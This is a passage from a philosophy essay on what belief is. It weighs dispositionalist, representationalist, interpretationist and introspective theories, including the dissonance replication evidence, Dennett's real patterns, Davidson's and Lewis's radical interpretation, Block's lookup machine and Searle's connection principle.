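Schwitzgebel replies that "because" doesn't always introduce an inner cause. A glass can break because it was fragile, and a curve can get steeper because its equation is exponential. Pober and Schwitzgebel add that some philosophers identify a disposition with its underlying basis. On that view a disposition can be a cause, even if naming it explains as little about the mechanism as calling something a poison does. This seems enough to answer the objection that dispositions can't cause anything. Something inside the driver must still make her turn the wheel, but the argument doesn't show that it is a single item that means the bridge is closed.

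In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if cognitive science identified the structure people have when they believe that their daughter is at school. By 2022 he was less ready to give it up. In his article for psychologists, he imagined that every extravert had an internal switch set to "E" and wrote that we still needn't define extraversion by the switch. The later position fits better with his argument about Trina and Jordan, because finding a structure in humans wouldn't settle what anyone built differently believes.

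### Sorting cards and hidden numbers

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also claim that psychologists have found regularities that make sense only if beliefs are stored representations. In a study that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956, people told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer errors than people told to make the same pile described as non-diamonds and non-hearts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that the second group represented its task with negations, so someone who saw a spade had to recognise it as a spade and then work out that it was neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist who says that one group was disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly only restates the result.

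Negation is well known to slow people down, so the finding is fairly safe. A dispositionalist can add that the two groups also differed in what they silently said to themselves, but would still have to explain why this mattered. The study supports the view that thoughts have structure. But it tested instructions that people were following at the time, so it gives little evidence about whether someone stores a sentence for each belief she isn't currently thinking about.

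In 2012 Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", followed by a 3 that appeared too briefly for them to notice. People responded faster to an 8 after the hidden 3, but not to a 3 after a hidden 8. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind draws this kind of inference, called modus ponens, automatically and by responding to the form of the thoughts. One paper is a narrow basis for a claim about all inference. The participants also had no reason to believe the sentence, so the result concerns how people process conditionals, not specifically what they do with their beliefs.

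They also rely on semantic priming, in which someone who has just read "doctor" recognises "nurse" as a word more quickly than "tree". Psychologists have confirmed this effect many times (the disputed kind of priming is a different one, which is supposed to change how people behave). The effect suggests that the mind stores concepts with links between them, and a person could have linked concepts of doctor and nurse whatever she believed about either.

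### A dull task and a dollar

The experiments on cognitive dissonance are more directly about belief. According to dissonance theory, people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and they relieve it in the easiest way available. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith tested this in 1959. Their participants spent a long time turning knobs for no purpose, then agreed to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Some were paid 20 dollars for this and others 1 dollar. Those paid 1 dollar later said they liked the task more than those paid 20 dollars did.

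People paid 1 dollar liked the task more than people paid 20, the opposite of what we would expect if rewards simply made people like things. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that 20 dollars was a good enough reason to lie. People paid only 1 dollar had lied for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people, so they came to believe that the task had been fun and that they hadn't really lied. As psychofunctionalists, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count this sort of regularity as part of what makes a state a belief, so it matters a great deal to them whether the regularity is real.

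Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the general design in many laboratories. They adapted an experiment by Croyle and Cooper rather than the one with the dollars. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, either with or without a strong sense that they could refuse, and others wrote on a neutral topic. People who felt free to refuse had no excuse for what they wrote, so according to dissonance theory they should have changed their minds more.

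The researchers found no significant difference in attitude change between the high-choice and low-choice groups. They found the same pattern when they varied the exclusions and the measure of attitude. People who wrote against their own opinion did change more than those who wrote neutral essays, but this needn't involve dissonance, since people who have to think up arguments for a view may find some of them convincing. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a plan for reanalysing the data, puts the sample at 3,822 participants in 18 countries.

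The failed replication makes Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 result harder to rely on, because it used choice as they had used money, to give some people an excuse and deny it to others. It doesn't prove that their result was a fluke. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentators on the replication, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) say that much of the wider dissonance literature also suffers from small samples and a lack of open-science practices.

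### Albums, rumours and a failed prophecy

In another classic method, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people might rank a dozen albums, choose one of two that they ranked nearly equal, and then rank them all again. They tend to rank the chosen album higher than before and the other lower. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that this happens only in people who don't remember their first ranking, and that the effect is considerably larger in patients with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new explicit memories. From this, the two infer that people justify their choices unconsciously.

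According to the same plan, psychologists have raised many concerns about whether this procedure is valid. One possible problem is that a ranking measures preferences only roughly. If someone ranks two albums sixth and seventh and then takes the seventh, she may have slightly preferred it from the start, and her second ranking is likely to show this even if her preferences haven't changed. Amnesia wouldn't prevent this shift in ranking, but people who remembered their first ranking might repeat it, which would hide the shift. So this explanation could also account for the results in people with intact memory, and the amnesiacs' results are weaker evidence for unconscious reasoning than they first seem.

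The sleeper effect supports the representationalists better. Someone reads a false rumour about a politician, sees that it comes from a newspaper she distrusts and rejects it. Weeks later the rumour influences her more than it did at first. The evidence for this effect comes from Kumkale and Albarracín's 2004 review of many studies. A natural explanation is that she stored the rumour and gradually lost its connection with the source. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask how a mere disposition could grow stronger without being exercised. Some dispositions can, as when an iron gate becomes more fragile as it rusts, but the stored rumour's lost connection with its source explains why this particular change occurs.

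Even so, a stored rumour is not obviously a belief. As Schwitzgebel reports, Mandelbaum holds that someone who hears "dogs are made of paper" believes it, even after rejecting it as absurd, because the representation is stored and begins to influence her thinking. Schwitzgebel would say that she has the representation but not the belief. The experiments can't settle the disagreement, because both can accept the same account of what happens in her memory.

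Finally, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum claim that people with very strong beliefs become more convinced when the facts go against them. They cite *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book in which Festinger and two colleagues described a group that expected a catastrophe. Critics have recently used archival evidence to challenge the book, and *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the dissonance replication, discusses this archival work together with research on conscription and fraternity hazing. Even before this criticism, the book was not strong support for a law about belief, because it described one group and had no comparison group.

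### How much of the argument survives?

The results that have held up best are about thinking in general. They give good reason to believe that people think with structured representations, and Schwitzgebel can agree, because he denies only that believing consists in having them. If science is to define the role of belief, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum need results specifically about how people form and change beliefs, and the most famous of these are now the most doubtful. The sleeper effect remains, and it shows that a stored content can matter even when the person would disown it.

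Losing dissonance theory wouldn't refute representationalism. Fodor's arguments never depended on it, and a representationalist could use another part of psychology to specify the role of belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can still say that if structured representations best explain how people reason, we should count those representations as the beliefs. But they wanted laws of belief that were well enough established to justify overruling our ordinary judgements about who believes what, and at present they have few such laws.

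### Are such beliefs real?

If beliefs are not neatly stored items, someone might conclude that they are not quite real. Krzysztof Posłajko draws a mild version of this conclusion in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024). As Schwitzgebel presents his view, Posłajko thinks the ordinary concept of belief is deep, because people take beliefs to be stored inner states that cause what we do. If no such states form a natural kind, he thinks, the concept is misleading and we should revise it. But he still holds that beliefs exist, so he isn't an eliminativist. He thinks it can be both true and useful to say that the driver believes the bridge is closed, and that people are wrong only about what sort of thing her belief is.

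Schwitzgebel doubts that ordinary people are so clearly committed to inner causes. They often talk as if beliefs were items in storage, but they would also readily say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous, without asking what is inside it. They say that people act "because" of their beliefs, but this is weak evidence of a commitment to inner causes, since we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. He thinks the everyday concept of belief includes both the idea of an inner cause and the idea of a pattern of dispositions, and that we can make it more precise in either direction, depending on what we want it for.

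If Posłajko accepted this, his view would differ little from Schwitzgebel's. Schwitzgebel gives conscious experience a larger part in belief, and he is more willing to call something real even if it doesn't form a natural kind. He makes a comparison with fish, an everyday category that doesn't match a single natural group in biology, and sees no reason to call fish unreal.

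## Is believing a matter of being best interpreted as a believer?

Interpretationists agree with dispositionalists that the driver believes the bridge is closed because of a pattern in her behaviour, not because of what produces it, but they identify the pattern differently. Schwitzgebel starts from the dispositions people associate with one particular belief, including private ones such as feeling surprised. An interpretationist starts from everything the driver does and asks which beliefs and desires together would make the best sense of it. On this view, the driver has the beliefs that interpretation includes. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, quotes a recent definition by David Chalmers, on which a system believes that P if interpreting it as believing that P makes sense of its behaviour and helps predict what it will do in a wide range of cases.

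According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach appeals to people who hope to explain the mind in physical terms. Most philosophers take behaviour to be physical, so a theory about observable behaviour serves that aim better than one that mentions private feelings.

The answer depends largely on what makes an interpretation the best. Daniel Dennett judges interpretations mainly by how well they predict the person's behavior, while Donald Davidson and David Lewis judge them by how reasonable they make the person seem.

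### Three ways to predict an alarm clock

Someone who wants to know when an alarm clock will ring could examine its springs or battery and apply the laws of physics. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It always works in principle, but it is usually far too laborious. An easier method is to assume that the clock will do what its makers designed it to do, so that if the alarm is set for seven, it will ring at seven. This is the design stance, and one can use it without knowing what the clock is made of. It fails if the clock is broken or full of liquid helium, and then one has to go back to physics.

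A predictor can also take the intentional stance toward people, and toward some animals and machines, by treating them as rational agents. She works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will act in the way that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

Dennett gives rules for attributing beliefs and desires. An interpreter should attribute to an agent all the truths that the agent's experience has made available and that bear on its interests. The driver has read the email and wants to get to work, so she believes that the bridge is closed. She probably has no belief about how many words the email contained, though she could have counted them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will mostly mention true ones. If the email was a hoax, the driver's true belief that she received an official-looking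 message explains her false belief about the bridge. The interpreter also attributes basic desires, such as those for food, comfort and survival, without asking for further reasons. The interpreter assumes at first that the agent is perfectly rational, then lowers this expectation as needed.

Dennett holds that to believe that P is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes the belief that P. An obvious worry is that anything would then have beliefs. One could interpret a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and this would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett replies that we learn nothing new from this interpretation, because we already knew that the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs to fit.

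A thermostat is harder to exclude, because we might say that it believes the room is too cold and wants to make it warmer. But the same device connected to a water tank would regulate the water level just as well, so nothing about its organisation makes its states concern heat. Dennett imagines improving it by adding an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes its insides more complicated and leaves fewer places where it could work properly. Eventually, only one account of what its states are about is sensible in practice, though Dennett sees no magic moment at which it becomes a believer.

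Dennett reverses Fodor's order of explanation. Fodor says the driver has a belief because she has an inner representation that does a certain job. Dennett says we can already interpret her as a believer, and we call something inside her a representation because of how it helps to regulate her behaviour.

DeVita objects that the intentional stance lets us attribute too much. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to find the dust in a flat, but he thinks this doesn't describe what is really happening. Dennett could agree that the vacuum cleaner has nothing like human desire, because he claims only that it has a simple version of the same pattern. The objection does show that Dennett uses "believes" more broadly than most people do, since they expect a believer to be like them in other ways too.

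### Bars in the noise

*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) uses a set of pictures to answer the worry that beliefs may not be quite real if they are patterns that people only roughly fit. Each picture is a grid of ten rows of ninety dots. A program filled each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which made five black bars. It then switched the colour of some dots, from 1 per cent of them in the clearest picture to 50 per cent in the least clear.

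On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot, even if nobody has thought of that description. Each picture has 900 dots, so a full list takes 900 bits. In the clearest picture, only about nine dots are wrong, and each can be identified with ten bits, so the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions take little more than 90 bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong, the list of exceptions would take about 2,250 bits, more than the full list of dots. But a more efficient code that uses the fact that three in four dots are right needs only about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern, though the saving is small. With half the dots wrong, no description is shorter than the full list, so there is no longer a pattern.

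The savings in calculation can be enormous in more complicated cases. John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, returning to their original shape every four steps. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer from gliders and similar objects, using about ten trillion cells. Someone who knew the rule could work out the computer's next move by calculating every cell. Someone who saw that it was playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or a stray object might collide with the computer, but she would avoid trillions of calculations.

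Dennett thinks we save the same sort of effort when we predict that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his position soft instrumentalism and compares beliefs to the equator. There is no red line around the Earth, but we still say something true about a country's location when we say it is on the equator.

Fodor can accept that the pattern in behaviour is real. He expects it to come from a cleaner pattern in the brain, which forgetfulness and other interference partly hide, just as a simple rule lay behind the spoiled bars. Dennett answers with another set of pictures, which he made by starting with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly applying a process in which three neighbouring dots "voted" on whether to be black or white. This gradually produced bars with fairly sharp edges, although the program contained no instruction to draw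 an edge. Beliefs may likewise seem to have sharp edges because we report them in separate words and sentences. The example shows that the success of everyday psychology is not enough to establish a language of thought, but it doesn't refute Fodor, and Dennett himself thinks some mild version of the hypothesis will probably turn out to be true.

However, the test of a shorter description is weak. Passing it shows that human behaviour contains a real pattern of the kind that belief talk describes, but many other descriptions of the same behaviour would also pass. Dennett tells us to prefer the descriptions that give the most prediction for the least effort. That is sensible advice about which description to use, but it is less obvious that what someone believes should depend on that effort.

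### Starting without a dictionary

Davidson approached interpretation through language. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he asked how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker without already knowing the speaker's language or beliefs. Suppose the interpreter can at least tell which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and when. Kurt, for example, accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. The natural conclusion is that the sentence means that it is raining and that Kurt can see that it is. But he would behave the same way if the sentence meant that the sun was shining and he was wrong about the weather every time.

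The difficulty is that what Kurt accepts depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution is to assume that Kurt is mostly right about things he is well placed to judge. She can then work as follows:

1. She notes the circumstances in which Kurt and his neighbours accept each sentence.
2. She supposes that they are generally right, and so that "Es regnet" is true when someone says it if and only if it is raining near the speaker at the time.
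3. She looks for a theory of what the individual words contribute, from which a statement of this kind follows for every sentence of the language, including ones she has never heard.
4. She uses the theory to identify mistakes. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when a neighbour's sprinkler is wetting the window, she can now say that he falsely believes it is raining.

The assumption in the second step is the principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into principles of coherence and correspondence. Roughly, an interpreter should take the speaker's beliefs to be consistent with one another (coherence) and to be mostly true beliefs about the things around him that prompt them (correspondence).

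Davidson thinks charity is part of what having beliefs amounts to, rather than only a good way to start interpreting someone, and that no creature could have mostly false beliefs. One reason is that a belief has to be about something. Stoutland, in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*, quotes him as saying that a belief about something requires "endless true beliefs" about it. If an ancient writer says that the earth is flat, we assume he also thinks that it is beneath his feet, that it is large and that crops grow in it. If he denied all this, we would start to doubt that he was talking about the earth.

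This is a good argument that people can't be wrong about everything in a subject. The claim that most of their beliefs are true is harder to establish, partly because nobody knows how to count beliefs. Dennett also doubts that beliefs can be counted, but he thinks the claim is nearly trivial anyway. Democritus may have been wrong about all of physics, but he also had countless true, ordinary beliefs about things like where he lived and what makes a good pair of sandals.

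Davidson's method also makes belief depend heavily on language, and he concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs.

### Karl as a physical system

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, poses a similar problem about a man called Karl, but gives us far more information. We know every physical fact about Karl, including the mass and charge of each of his particles, his whole physical history, and what he would have done had things been different. Lewis asks us to work out from these facts what Karl believes and wants, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean.

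Several constraints connect the physical facts with the answers. The most important are these:

- **Rationalisation:** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reason to do what he does. If his arm goes up, he should want something that he thinks raising it would achieve.
- **Charity:** Karl should believe and want what we would believe and want in his place, if we had lived his life and had his evidence.
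- **Truthfulness:** his sentences should have meanings on which he generally tries to say what he believes.

Lewis's preferred method uses the first two constraints to find Karl's attitudes and only then uses truthfulness to find out what his words mean. Karl could therefore have beliefs even if he never spoke.

Lewis's charity also requires an interpreter to attribute a false belief when we would hold it in the person's place, so it differs from an instruction to make people right as often as possible. If the driver has read a convincing hoax that the bridge is closed, she ought to believe it, even though the bridge is open, because we would believe it too. Davidson also allowed for mistakes that an interpreter can explain, but Lewis makes the allowance part of the principle.

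Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine Karl's attitudes, not how we could discover them. The all-knowing interpreter is a vivid way to put that question, and no one has to carry out the interpretation. The constraints on interpretation come from common-sense psychology, so the account is close to Lewis's functionalism, in which the platitudes of common sense also fix what mental words stand for.

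### Betting on the weather

Rationalisation alone leaves open much about what a person believes. Suppose a woman can have one of two tickets. One wins a prize if it rains tomorrow, and the other wins the same prize if it stays dry. If she doesn't mind which she gets, it seems to follow that she thinks rain is exactly as likely as not.

It follows only if she would value the prize equally in both kinds of weather. According to standard decision theory, a ticket is worth the chance that it wins multiplied by the value of what it wins. If not winning is worth nothing to her, these interpretations all fit her choice:

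| Her confidence in rain | Value of prize if it rains | Value of prize if it is dry | Worth of rain ticket | Worth of dry ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Offering her more bets doesn't help. On the top row's interpretation, a bet that gives her something worth *r* if it rains and something worth *d* if it is dry is worth 0.5*r* + 0.5*d*. On the next row's interpretation, the same bet is worth 0.8*r* + 0.2 × 4*d*, which is 0.8*r* + 0.8*d*, or 1.6 times as much. This is true of every bet on tomorrow's weather, so the two interpretations always rank the bets in the same order.

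Seeing whether she takes an umbrella would not help either, because an interpreter who thinks she is 0.8 confident of rain can explain her choice by saying that she cares less about what happens to her on wet days, including whether she gets soaked.

We can use Lewis's principle of charity to choose between them. Suppose the woman has seen no forecast and knows only that it rains there on about half the days at that time of year. Suppose also that the prize is £50, which she could spend equally well in any weather. In her place, we would be about 0.5 confident of rain and would value the money the same either way, so the top row is the best interpretation. If she has just heard a reliable forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain, and the prize is a day's hire of a rowing boat, the middle row is better. She has good reason to expect rain and to want the boat more if it is dry.

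The principle gives a less clear answer if she has heard the forecast but the prize is money. We must say either that she ignores good evidence or that she has a strange preference for being rich on dry days. Perhaps she distrusts forecasts, in which case her past would show it. But if nothing in her history explains either oddity, the constraints don't determine which interpretation is worse.

We can usually find out how likely someone thinks rain is by asking her, but only because we already know what her words mean. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson compares interpreting speech with explaining choices. Accepting a sentence depends on both belief and meaning, just as a choice depends on both belief and desire, and we can't observe any of these by itself.

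### What counts as her evidence?

We could use charity to choose between the rows because we took for granted what the woman had heard and seen. Two more recent versions of interpretationism give a larger role to what a person has heard and seen.

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), J. Robert G. Williams argues that the right interpretation is the one that makes the agent most reasonable, and that being reasonable takes more than consistency. Suppose we interpret a person as believing that nothing exists outside a small bubble around her, and as wanting only things inside it. With suitable adjustments, this interpretation would make sense of everything she does. But her evidence gives her no reason to believe in the bubble, so a more ordinary interpretation makes her more reasonable. Her evidence depends on what her perceptual states represent, which Williams explains with a teleosemantic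 theory of the kind that Dretske and Neander defended. On his view, then, interpretation determines what she believes and desires, but not what her perceptual states represent.

Adam Pautz agrees that interpretation has to start from something that isn't a result of interpretation, but he thinks it should start from conscious experience. In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* (2021), he argues that what someone experiences determines what she has reason to believe, and that the best interpretation is the one that makes best sense of her given those experiences. If he is right, a creature that behaved exactly like the driver but had no experiences would lack this kind of evidence, and so might have no beliefs.

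Both proposals solve the puzzle about the bubble better than rationalisation does, but they give up some of the theory's original ambition. Williams inherits the teleosemanticists' problems with frogs and Swampman, and Pautz must explain experience in physical terms before he can explain belief that way. Both also rely on facts about what people ought to believe, which makes belief more mysterious to anyone who doubts that there are such facts or thinks they depend on us.

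### When two interpretations fit equally well

Even with all these constraints, two interpretations might be equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this idea to W. V. Quine, who argued that nothing makes one translation of a language uniquely correct. Interpretationists can't say that one of two equally good interpretations is the true one, because they think having a belief just is being best interpreted as having it.

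Davidson was not alarmed that two different interpretations could fit the same person equally well. Temperature is no less real because water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and two interpretations may likewise be different ways to record the same facts about a person.

Dennett thinks the comparison with temperature scales understates the problem, because two scales never disagree about what will happen. He imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behavior very well, though each allows for some mistakes. One day Brown's interpretation implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Brown would seem to have been right about her. But Jones has been right at other times when Brown was wrong, and over the years neither has done better or found a way to learn from the other's successes.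 Dennett concludes that both have found a real pattern, and that there may be no further fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs.

This is hard to accept about something so serious. Dennett concedes that a close examination of Ella in the last moments before she acts would have favoured Brown. He says that this means switching to the design or physical stance, and that neither interpreter claimed to predict at that level of detail. But the detail seems relevant. If something in Ella had been preparing her to act for weeks, we would naturally say that Jones had missed what she intended, however often he had been right about her dinner orders. An interpretationist who agrees has to let facts about her inner workings help decide between interpretations, even when those facts don't show up in behaviour.

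Lewis took the opposite view of such ties. He was confident that if two very different interpretations perfectly satisfied all the constraints we had found, there must be others we had not yet found. This is more an expression of faith than an argument. But he accepted that when every interpretation fits badly, there may be no fact about which is right.

### Does belief depend on who is looking?

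If the driver believes something because an interpreter would say so, it seems she could gain or lose beliefs when the interpreter changes. Robert Nozick raised a version of this objection, suggesting that beings far cleverer than us might predict everything we do from physics alone. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, just as an engineer does not need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat.

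Dennett replies that such beings, whom he imagines as Martians, would miss something. They can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order 500 shares, but they don't see that countless different movements, by different people, would have had the same effect on the market because they would all have been orders for 500 shares. He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner ask her husband on the telephone to buy some wine, because he is bringing his boss home to dinner. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate every turn and every narrowly avoided collision on the way, so the human's success looks like magic to him.

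The Martian doesn't need the intentional stance, but it would work if he took it. Dennett says that we can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. This answers both Nozick's objection and the complaint that the theory is circular because interpreters need beliefs too. The driver would have believed that the bridge was closed even if nobody else had existed to interpret her, since the pattern would still have been there.

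Dennett's answer works less well if interpreters disagree about what makes an interpretation good. Devin Curry argues in *Interpretivism and Norms* (2020) that people use different standards for attributing beliefs in different situations. The driver's colleague wants to know which road she will take. Her employer may want to know whether she has an excuse for being late, and so may care more about what she ought to have realised. Curry concludes that interpretationists should accept that what someone believes can be indeterminate between groups of interpreters. Dennett allows for something similar. He grants that two cultures might attribute different beliefs to the same person, but adds that how well each set of attributions predicted that person's behaviour would still be an objective fact.

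This view makes belief relative to an interpreter's standard, much as being tall is relative to a standard of height. Belief is still not a matter of opinion, because an interpreter can be wrong by her own standard. But the question of whether someone believes something may have no answer until we say why we want to know. Anyone who thinks there is always a plain fact about what a person believes will regard that as a refutation of the view.

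### People who don't make sense

Interpretationists assume that people are rational, but people often aren't. Suppose the driver knows that the longer road takes 40 minutes and that she has to be at work by nine, but sets off at half past eight expecting to be on time. She may have misremembered how long the road takes, or added 40 minutes to half past eight and got nine, or never put the two facts together. No interpretation makes her perfectly rational, and each of these makes her slightly irrational in a different way.

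Dennett says that in cases such as self-deception or apparently contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes. He compares the person to an amplifier that has partly melted. An engineer can describe its physical condition but can't draw its wiring diagram, because it no longer has one. He adds that it is an objective fact that the person is in such a condition.

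That seems right for some people with severe delusions or memory loss, but excessive for someone who is merely late. Observing more behaviour will often settle the question. If we ask the driver how long the road takes and she says 40 minutes, she hasn't misremembered. If we ask her to add 40 minutes to half past eight and she gets it right, she probably just failed to do the sum that morning. Lewis's version of charity also helps, because under it we attribute to her the beliefs we would have in her place, and we too fail to do sums when we are in a hurry.

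For an interpretationist, a person can be only so irrational and still have beliefs. A representationalist can say that someone has any combination of beliefs, however absurd, if the right items are in the belief box. Dennett mentions a man in a bar who rang a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when he learned that they aren't. We can imagine a story that would convince us he really believed they were. We can't easily do this for someone who says that rabbits are birds, that birds are numbers and that he had both for breakfast, and we would probably conclude that we didn't understand him. The interpretationist can explain this reaction, whereas the representationalist has to say that this second speaker might believe exactly what he says and that we merely find it hard to believe that he does.

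### A machine with every answer written down

The hardest case for interpretationism is a machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person replies, it searches for one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It can hold a discussion, appear to change its mind when given good reasons, and make jokes, but it only ever finds lines and copies them. Block said that it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that the intelligence we seem to find in it belongs to the programmers.

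Block aimed his example at the view that intelligence is a capacity to respond sensibly, but it works equally well against interpretationism about belief. We could predict the machine's replies from the intentional stance as well as we predict a person's, and by Dennett's test the pattern in them would be just as real. With a body, a camera and a longer list, the machine could also take the detour. Yet most people would say it has no beliefs.

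One reply is that nobody could build a machine that converses just by looking up answers. If there were only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, a conversation in which a person typed thirty remarks could go in 10^90 ways, and the observable universe is thought to contain only about 10^80 atoms. Dennett makes the related point that the number of situations a person can deal with grows so quickly that her brain must rely on some compact and flexible way to represent them. So anything in our world that we could interpret as richly as we interpret people would have to do much more internally than look up answers.

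This is a good reason to trust behaviour as evidence of belief, but it isn't enough for a theory of what belief consists in. Dennett says that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer. If that were so, it would hold for the machine too, whether or not there were enough atoms to build it.

When we learn that Block's machine does nothing except search a list, we seem to learn something about whether it believes what it types, not just about how it produces its answers. An interpretationist could reply that the machine does have beliefs and that we hesitate only because we know how it works. After all, we credited Schwitzgebel's alien with opinions about dungarees without asking what was inside it. But we had assumed that the alien had feelings and drew conclusions, and we know that the machine does neither.

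The remaining option is to add a condition on inner processing. The theory could require that a believer's responses don't come from a list with a separate entry for every occasion. It could also require that the same inner state helps to produce many different responses, so that whatever makes the driver say "It's closed" also helps to make her turn off before the river. Block's machine fails this test because it uses unrelated entries to say that the bridge is closed in two different conversations. If the condition is too strict, it will also exclude Block's Martian scientists, whose minds work differently from ours.

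A condition on inner workings is easiest for Lewis to add, because the physical facts about Karl, the person being interpreted, already include everything inside him. By 1983 Lewis also thought he had posed the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", because he had ignored what the same inner states do in others of Karl's kind. Dennett and Davidson would have to change their views more, by saying that something's inner workings help determine whether it has beliefs at all, and that the best interpretation determines only which beliefs it has.

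## Is a belief what seems true to the believer, and can introspection report it?

Block's list-searching machine can type that the bridge is closed, but presumably nothing seems true to it, and many people will think this is why it has no beliefs. The introspective criterion can be a constitutive claim, that believing consists in feeling that something is true or being disposed to feel it, or an evidential claim, that people can find out what they believe by reflection, whatever beliefs are. A philosopher can accept either claim without the other. Fodor could trust the driver to report what is in her belief box, and someone who thinks belief is a feeling might also think people describe their feelings badly.

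### Feeling convinced

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume asked what believing something adds to merely thinking of it. He imagined two people reading the same book, one as a romance and the other as true history. They get the same ideas in the same order, but the one who takes it for history conceives the people and events in a livelier way. Hume concluded that a belief is a lively idea that we associate with something we are now experiencing. This can't be quite right, since a good novel is often livelier than a dull history, and believing that 7 is a prime number isn't vivid at all. In an appendix the following year, Hume said more cautiously that an idea we assent to feels different from one we make up.

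L. Jonathan Cohen gave a more careful version in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He treats believing P as a disposition normally to feel, when attending to the matter, that P is true and its denial false, whether or not one is willing to act or reason accordingly. Like Bratman, he distinguishes this from accepting P, a policy of using P as a premise. A lawyer who feels sure that his client is guilty can decide to accept, for the length of the trial, that the client is innocent, but he can't simply decide to feel that this is true. Smithies's view is similar.

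On these accounts, the paralysed driver still believes that the bridge is closed, because he still feels sure of it. It is harder to say which feeling counts. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and don't believe they are unequal. Cohen can reply that the lines only look that way, and that nobody who has measured them feels convinced. A compulsive checker who has just locked his door is a harder case. He remembers locking it and would bet heavily that it is locked, yet he feels with great force that it isn't. Most of us would say that he believes it is locked, so his strongest feeling is not the one that makes a belief. Real conviction seems to be the feeling that goes with treating a matter as settled, but this description identifies the feeling by its functional role.

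### Searle's sleeper

The driver feels nothing in dreamless sleep, but she still believes that the bridge is closed. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle asked what fact about a sleeping man makes it true that he believes Denver is the capital of Colorado. Searle could find nothing going on in the man except the activity of neurons. He answered that some features of the man's brain can cause a conscious thought about Denver, much as the liquid in a closed bottle is bleach because it can bleach things. Searle generalized this into the connection principle, which holds that every unconscious mental state must be accessible in principle to consciousness.

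His argument depends on what he called aspectual shape, the particular way in which a mental state represents a thing. Lois Lane can think of one man as Superman or as Clark Kent, and these are different thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives a simplified version of the argument:

1. Every mental state that is about something has an aspectual shape.
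2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have aspectual shapes.
3. So every mental state that is about something is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

The second step is the weak one. Searle held that no facts about neurons or behaviour could make a sleeper's belief a belief about Superman rather than about Clark Kent. Fodor thinks a difference between two mental names could, and people need not be conscious of their mental names. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore say Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would separate real aboutness from an imitation of it. They add that cognitive scientists, who have had a good deal of success without the principle, have mostly been unimpressed.

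The phrase "accessible in principle" is also unclear. If it means that the driver could bring the belief to mind now, it excludes beliefs that she has repressed or can't recall without help. If it means that some possible change to her brain would make the state conscious, it may exclude nothing. Searle wanted the principle to exclude the unconscious rules of grammar that linguists attribute to speakers. Fodor and Lepore argue that no reading of the principle is both plausible and strong enough to threaten cognitive science in this way.

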